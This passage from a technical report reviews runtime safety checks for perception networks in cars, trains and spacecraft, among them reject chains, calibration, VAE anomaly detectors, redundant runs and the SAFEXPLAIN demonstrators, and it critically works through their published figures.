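The second experiment, on the surface temperature of Lake Geneva, was less successful. The vine's 95% intervals contained 97% of the training temperatures but only 85% of the test temperatures, missing three times as often as intended. Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off, covered 86% of the test temperatures with intervals about a degree wider. The network took six days to train, so Tagasovska and colleagues trained it only once and had no ensemble for comparison. An assessor could accept from the first experiment that 95% of prices in that test set fell within the interval,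 but neither experiment shows that the method's 95% intervals are reliable in general.

Speed is another obstacle, since the vine took about 1.5 seconds per prediction for the flats and 2.1 seconds for the lake. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. Tagasovska and colleagues expected better code to make the vine much faster. They had already saved time by fitting only its first two to five levels and treating the rest as independent. The lake network had 64 values in its last hidden layer, and adding the answer gives 65 variables, or 2,080 pairs. Five levels cover 310 of those pairs. If there is important dependence in the others, the intervals will not reflect it.

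The method is a candidate for checking a supplier's finished model. However, neither experiment used a network that recognises objects in camera images, so users would need to measure the method's coverage and speed on their own task.

### A chain of models that can decline to answer

An uncertainty estimate can serve as a safety mechanism if the system acts on it. *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of three networks that classify road signs. Before each classifier runs, a second network, called a meta-classifier, uses the image to estimate the probability that the classifier will be correct. If the estimate exceeds 0.9, the classifier labels the image. Otherwise, the image passes to the next pair. If the third meta-classifier's estimate is also too low, the chain rejects the image and triggers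 a safety measure, such as slowing the car or pointing its lights at the sign.

The models specialise because they train on different sets of images. Model 1 trains on all the training images, model 2 on those that the first meta-classifier rejects, and model 3 on those that the first two reject. After training model 2, Aldomà and colleagues retrain the first meta-classifier to account for how well model 2 handles the image. This technique, called learning to defer, lets the chain pass an image to the next model when that model is likely to do better.

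The experiment used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with 35,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing, across 43 types of sign. Model 1 alone classified 62.5% of the test images correctly and 37.5% (4,738) incorrectly. The chain classified 64.1% correctly and 7.9% (1,003) incorrectly, and rejected the other 28.0%. It classified only 202 more images correctly than model 1 alone, so nearly all of the reduction in errors came from rejecting predictions.

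The 7.9% is a share of all the images, including those that the chain rejected. A car acts only on the answers it receives, and 11.0% of those were wrong. The rate rose at each stage:

| Answer from | Images answered | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,358 | 700 | 9.5% |
| Model 2 | 1,309 | 161 | 12.3% |
| Model 3 | 430 | 142 | 33.0% |
| Whole chain | 9,097 | 1,003 | 11.0% |

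If the meta-classifiers' estimates were accurate, a threshold of 0.9 would keep the share of wrong answers below 10% at every stage. Models 2 and 3 exceeded this limit by more than chance is likely to explain. A more likely cause is that each new meta-classifier trains on all the images, while in use the third receives only those that the first two have rejected. Its estimates could be right on average over all images but far too high for the difficult ones.

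A third of model 3's answers are wrong, so it helps only if a wrong answer is less than about three times as harmful as a rejection. Misreading a stop sign could be far more harmful than slowing down, in which case the chain would be safer without model 3, although it would reject more images.

Rejections also have drawbacks, and some were unnecessary. Model 1 would have correctly classified 937 of the 3,533 rejected images, or more than a quarter. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that the "vast majority" of rejected images would have been misclassified. This is true for model 3, which would have misclassified 88% of them, but less clearly true for model 1, which would have misclassified 73%. A car that slowed for every rejection would slow at more than one sign in four, and drivers behind it might not expect that.

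The models were also very weak for this dataset. Each had three small layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and no convolutional layers, which image networks normally use to detect local patterns. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) reports that one modern network reached 99.9% accuracy on the benchmark, or about one mistake per thousand images, without rejecting any. The chain made 79 mistakes per thousand while rejecting 280.

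Aldomà and colleagues note that engineers could put better models in the chain, but the chain might then help less. A meta-classifier learns from the model's mistakes, and a network that is 99.9% accurate would make only about 35 mistakes on a training set of this size. Those mistakes may also be harder to predict. The experiment supports the claim that rejection can remove most of a weak model's errors, but it doesn't show that the same chain would improve a network good enough to use in a car.

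A meta-classifier's score also doesn't show why a prediction is doubtful. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hoarau, 2025) proposes rejecting predictions based on their epistemic uncertainty, which would at least identify one cause. The ensembling component in SAFEXPLAIN's DLLib software instead combines several warnings, merging model predictions with signals from supervisors.

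### Checking the threshold

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. A calibrated model need not be accurate. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence, it is calibrated, and a supervisor can use its estimates. The danger is a model that is confident but wrong. *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions* (Abeyrathna and Hafver, 2025), from the certification company DNV, describes this as a major challenge.

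To check a threshold such as 0.9, a team needs labelled images that were not used to train the models or choose the threshold. The team should plot the models' confidence against the observed share of correct answers, separately for each stage and for conditions such as dusk or rain. In the road-sign chain, the total error rate of 11.0% is only slightly above what the threshold implies, so looking at the total alone would miss the 33.0% error rate at model 3.

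The team also needs an upper limit on the error rate. Model 1's measured rate is 9.5%, but the true rate could be about 10.1% at 95% confidence, so even this stage doesn't quite support a claim of "below 10%". A stricter target of 1% again takes about 300 answers without a mistake. The whole chain would need about 420 images to give that many answers, while Model 3, which answers only 3.4% of images, would need about 8,800.

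Conformal prediction is a more formal way to set a threshold, and IRT Saint Exupéry's DEEL project provides an open-source library for it called Puncc. In a simple version, engineers run the network on new labelled images and record the probability it gives each correct label. They set the threshold at the level that at least 95% of these probabilities reach. For each later image, the system lists every label whose probability reaches the threshold. The list contains the correct label at least 95% of the time on average, provided that the later images come from the same conditions.

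A system could accept an image when its list contains one label and reject it otherwise. But the 95% applies to all images together, and the mistakes could be concentrated among the accepted ones, so engineers still have to count the errors there. If 60% of images get a single label and all the mistakes are among them, 5 in every 60 accepted answers are wrong, or 8.3%.

Developers must repeat the check when they change the network, its size or the number of models in an ensemble, and when the system moves to new conditions. Sielemann and colleagues tested their 99.9% accurate network on three sets of computer-generated road signs, and its accuracy fell to between 77% and 89%. Some of the drop may come from the artificial images, but checking a threshold only on the original benchmark would still not show whether the system rejects the extra mistakes.

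## Checking inputs and outputs while the system runs

A network may be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, so a confidence threshold can miss it. SAFEXPLAIN's DLLib toolkit therefore includes separate detectors that compare new data with the training data. These detectors are variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal data. DLLib can apply them to the main network's input image, activations (internal values) and output.

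### How a variational autoencoder scores an image

The encoder of a VAE turns an image into a short list of latent variables, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn from those distributions.

Training keeps two quantities small. One is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. The other is the divergence from the prior, which measures how far the latent variables are from a standard bell curve. For one variable it is

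½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to 4.5 when μ = 3.

The standard way to turn a VAE into a detector has four steps:

1. Train it only on normal images, such as clear dusk images from the ODD.
2. Run it on other normal images and add the two quantities to get a score for each.
3. Set the threshold at the score that 99% of those images stay below.
4. In operation, raise an alarm whenever an image scores above the threshold.

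The third step sets the false alarm rate at about 1%, but normal images give no information about how many anomalies the detector will miss. To measure that, the team has to collect or simulate anomalies, and the result applies only to the kinds of anomaly tested.

Small objects are easy to miss. Suppose the average error per pixel is 0.010 in an ordinary scene, and a dog covers 1% of the image with an error of 0.050. The average for the whole image rises by only 0.0004, to 0.0104, and ordinary scenes may vary by more than that. Engineers could divide the image into 100 patches and score each one separately, but if each patch had an independent 1% false alarm rate, 63% of normal images would trigger at least one alarm. Each patch would therefore need a much stricter threshold.

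### Foreign images that score as normal

VAEs and other generative models can score images unlike their training data as more normal than the training data itself. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The house-number pictures are smoother and less detailed, so their pixels are easier to predict.

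A railway camera could produce the same failure. Thick fog or a covered lens gives a smooth grey image, and a VAE may rebuild it almost perfectly. As a precaution, the system could raise an alarm for unusually low scores as well as high ones. A simple contrast check would also catch many of these images.

A second cause is the number of latent variables. With 128 standard normal variables, the squared distance from the centre averages 128 and typically varies by about 16. If an anomaly moves one variable from 0 to 3, which is very unusual for that variable, the total rises by only 9. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) describes normal data as lying near the "equators" of a high-dimensional sphere, where anomalies are hard to separate from normal data. Its method expresses the latent variables as angles and compresses the normal data towards one direction, which leaves more room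 for anomalies elsewhere.

Subtle changes in image quality can reduce a network's accuracy even when the scene is familiar. Caetano and colleagues (2025) address this problem with DisCoPatch, which uses a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from a variational autoencoder's imitations. The discriminator rescales each batch of inputs using the batch's own average and spread. These statistics differ between real images and imitations, and DisCoPatch uses such differences to detect unfamiliar images.

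Researchers often test anomaly detectors by treating one public dataset as normal and another as anomalous. A railway team has a harder task because its anomalous images show the same tracks and platforms as its normal ones and come from the same camera. It therefore needs to test any of these remedies on its own recordings.

### What each check can catch

The three places where DLLib can apply a VAE expose different problems:

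| Check | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | Glare, heavy noise, a new camera or an unfamiliar scene | A familiar image that the network gets wrong, or a fault in the network's calculation |
| Activations | Unusual processing of an ordinary-looking image, or some corrupted weights | An unfamiliar object that produces familiar activations, such as a dog that the network treats as a crouching person |
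| Output | An implausible result, such as a person four metres tall | A plausible but wrong result, or a missed person in a scene that is usually empty |

Input checks can also raise alarms about harmless differences, such as a newly painted station. Activation checks avoid some of these alarms because the paint may have little effect on the main network's activations. However, retraining or compressing the network changes those activations, so engineers must then at least recheck the threshold and may have to retrain the VAE.

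Output checks take little compute because a list of boxes contains far less data than an image. They can also use physical limits, which requires no training. For instance, if a docking target appears to move five metres between two frames, the detection is almost certainly wrong.

### False alarms at thirty frames a second

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would raise 1,080 false alarms an hour, too many for a car to brake at each one.

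Engineers can require three alarms in a row before the system reacts. If frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The system would then react falsely about once every nine hours.

But consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a raindrop that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause another in the next. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate is still 1%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of leading to another in the next frame. The alarms then form about 108 runs an hour, and 81% of them last at least three frames, so the system would react falsely about 87 times an hour. If a real anomaly occurred once every ten hours, there would be about 875 false reactions for each real one.

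The rule also delays detection, because the third alarm comes 67 milliseconds after the first. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.9 metres in that time. The rule may miss short anomalies too. If the detector has a 70% chance of flagging each abnormal frame, independently of the others, it has only a 34% chance of flagging all three frames of an anomaly that lasts a tenth of a second.

The team should therefore switch on the three-frame rule and measure false reactions per hour on continuous recordings, because shuffled test images would hide runs of consecutive errors. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one false reaction per 100 hours, it would need about 300 hours of representative driving with no false reactions.

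### Attacks and natural anomalies

Rain on the lens or someone trying to fool the network may trigger an alarm, and the alarm alone doesn't show which. Robert Lowe, Maria Ulan and colleagues addressed this problem for object detectors in *Differentiating Adversarial Attacks from Natural Sensory Anomalies in Object Detection* (2025), which CORDIS lists among SAFEXPLAIN's publications.

Telling rain from an attack matters because they call for different responses. In rain, the system can slow down, wait for a clearer frame or rely more on radar, and engineers can later collect more rainy images. After an attack, the next frame may be just as misleading, and collecting more rainy images won't help. The system should save the frames as evidence, alert the security team and stop relying on the camera until someone has investigated.

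Attacks also invalidate some of the failure-rate calculations in a safety case. Even if a supervisor blocks 99% of the dangerous errors that occur naturally, an attacker who finds one of the remaining 1% can cause it repeatedly.

*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise* (2021) presents an earlier method for telling attacked images from noisy ones. It uses a conditional VAE to rebuild each image with the help of the class label predicted by the protected classifier. If the classifier correctly labels a noisy picture of a cat, the VAE can still produce a similar cat. If an attack has made the classifier label the picture "dog", the VAE uses that wrong label and the rebuilt image matches the original poorly.

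A poor match only suggests that the label is wrong, and classifiers also mislabel images that nobody has attacked. Such a method could therefore report an attack when rain caused the mistake. It also has no label to use if an object detector misses the object. The 2021 paper warns that some attacks fool both the main network and its attack detector.

When the diagnosis is uncertain, the system can start with the same response for both causes. A train can immediately slow down and use another sensor, then decide whether to treat the event as an attack. If that decision is wrong, the result is a needless or late investigation, but the train is already in a safer state.

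### Running the model two or three times

Safety-critical computers often repeat a calculation to catch faults. In dual modular redundancy, the system runs it twice and treats any difference as an error. Triple modular redundancy adds a third run and a vote, so the system can continue after a fault in one run. Traditionally, correct results must match bit for bit.

A neural network that processes the same image twice will usually make the same mistake twice. In *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), Caro, Brando and Abella propose changing the input slightly and comparing the meaning of the results. The change, such as a little random noise, alters the calculation but should leave the right answer the same. For an object detector, the procedure could be:

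1. Copy the camera image and transform the copy, for example by flipping it left to right.
2. Run the model on both images.
3. Map the second result back by flipping its boxes.
4. Match boxes that have the same class, sufficient confidence and enough overlap.
5. With two runs, trigger a safety measure if they disagree. With three, accept a result that at least two runs support.

Suppose the image is 1,280 pixels wide, and the first run places a person between pixels 200 and 260. The second run, on the flipped copy, places the person between pixels 1,016 and 1,078, which maps back to 202 to 264 in the original. If the boxes have the same top and bottom, they share 91% of their combined area, so they agree.

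The transformation must suit the task. Flipping an image makes a "turn left" sign point right and may put a satellite's antenna on the wrong side. For docking, engineers could rotate the image slightly about its centre and then reverse that rotation in the estimated position and orientation. *Safexplain DIVRED*, an open-source tool from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, lets researchers experiment with such transformations on images and video. DLLib's redundancy component applies transformations that the user selects.

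#### Which errors the comparison exposes

If a passing particle flips a bit in one run and changes its answer, comparing that answer with the unaffected run's can expose the error. A permanently damaged part of a processor is harder to detect because it may affect both runs. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* explains that redundant runs on one graphics processor need some diversity, so that a single fault doesn't cause the same error twice. Transformed images help because different numbers pass through the damaged part.

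The comparison can also expose fragile predictions. If a network detects a person in the original image but not in a slightly noisier copy, there is reason to doubt the detection. Engineers can investigate by running the network on the original image again. A different result suggests a temporary hardware fault, while the same result suggests a fragile model or permanent hardware damage.

How much the extra runs help depends on the decision rule and on whether the errors are independent. In this illustration, each run misses 2% of people and reports a false person in 1% of empty scenes, and all errors are independent:

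| Rule for reporting a person | Misses | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 2% | 1% |
| Two runs, either detects | 0.04% | 1.99% |
| Two runs, both detect | 3.96% | 0.01% |
| Three runs, at least two detect | 0.12% | 0.03% |

In practice, some errors are common to all the runs. If half of the 2% miss rate comes from causes that affect every run, three runs would still miss about 1.03% of people, almost nine times the figure in the table. If a network never learnt to recognise someone lying down, every copy may miss that person. Other shared causes include a blinded camera, a corrupted weight that all runs use and a fault in the software that compares the results.

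*On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (Brando, Serra and colleagues, 2023) discusses using different networks as a further source of diversity. Different networks may share fewer mistakes, especially if they are trained on different data, but the team must develop and verify each one.

*ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a related idea to estimate uncertainty. It changes individual detected objects and measures how much their detection scores vary. Because it starts from detected objects, it is better suited to checking a doubtful detection than to finding a person the detector missed.

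#### The cost in computation

Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs, and transforming images and matching results takes some extra time. At 30 frames a second, the system has 33 milliseconds per frame. If one run takes 12 milliseconds, the system can fit two runs in sequence (24 milliseconds) but not three (36 milliseconds).

A processor with spare capacity can run the copies in parallel and finish sooner, but a brief disturbance might then affect all of them at once. Engineers could instead compare successive frames, which show nearly the same scene, but they would have to allow for movement and might miss objects that appear only briefly.

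### The docking demonstrator

SAFEXPLAIN's partners combined these kinds of checks in middleware, the software layer that connects and manages an application's parts. The released middleware has blocks for supervision, decisions, diagnostics and monitoring, and safety control (SAFEXPLAIN, 2025). The accompanying Core Demo is a small system whose blocks engineers can replace. HiPEAC's webinar announcement, *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), calls the demo "simplified" and its space, rail and car versions "toy examples".

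AIKO's fuller space demonstrator ran on an NVIDIA Orin AGX, a compact computer for robots and vehicles. At an event hosted by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, AIKO simulated a satellite approach while adding sensor noise, delaying frames and altering the model. The diagnostics checked for anomalies while the safety control module continuously assessed whether docking was still feasible.

Each of the three anomalies needs a different check. A VAE on the input could detect heavy noise if engineers had trained it on images with the ordinary noise of a real camera. A delayed frame looks normal, so the system has to check its timestamp. If the spacecraft is approaching at 10 centimetres a second, a position from a frame two seconds old is wrong by 20 centimetres. Changes to the model may show up in its activations or outputs, but two runs of the same altered model could give the same wrong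 answer.

When a check fails, the spacecraft needs a fallback. Far from the target, it may be able to hold its position or back away while it waits for reliable images. Close to contact, backing away could cause a collision, so the system has to detect problems while the spacecraft still has room to back away safely.

AIKO reports that the diagnostics detected every injected anomaly, but doesn't give the number of trials or false alarms. If each of the three kinds of anomaly was tested once, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. A detector that raised an alarm on every frame would also have caught every anomaly. The demonstration is evidence that the parts can work together on the target computer, but it doesn't establish the supervisor's detection rate.

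ResearchPlus's *Protecting AI guided spacecraft from cyber threats* describes separate research that did publish figures. The researchers' method for detecting attacks on a spacecraft's AI was 99.2% accurate in simulation and 96.3% accurate on real images, which they made with scaled physical models and real camera optics. The error rate was therefore more than four times higher on real images, at 3.7% compared with 0.8%. Because AIKO's approach is simulated, the size of that effect on its own detectors is unknown. Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms, and a safety case needs separate figures for each.

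### Cars and trains

NavInfo built the car demonstrator in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), one component detects lanes and objects, and another applies fixed rules for braking and collision warnings. A supervisor monitors detection quality and checks for anomalies. The middleware starts the components in a consistent order and monitors for faults. An overlay displays detections, warnings and the system's status.

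The description covers how the components fit together but includes no detection or false alarm rates. A simulator is well suited to measuring both because it records where every pedestrian is and lets engineers repeat the same scene hundreds of times, with and without a fault. They would still have to recalibrate the VAE's thresholds for a real camera, because a detector trained on CARLA's computer-generated streets might flag every real street as unfamiliar.

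In December 2023, SAFEXPLAIN planned to use cameras and deep learning to detect people or objects blocking a train's track or doors. In July 2025, insideHPC described a different use for the rail version of the Core Demo, which was to detect anomalies in signalling or in the train's onboard diagnostics. Neither account includes a measured detection rate. A requirement to detect people on the track at dusk needs its own tests with images of people, even if the system detects signalling faults well.
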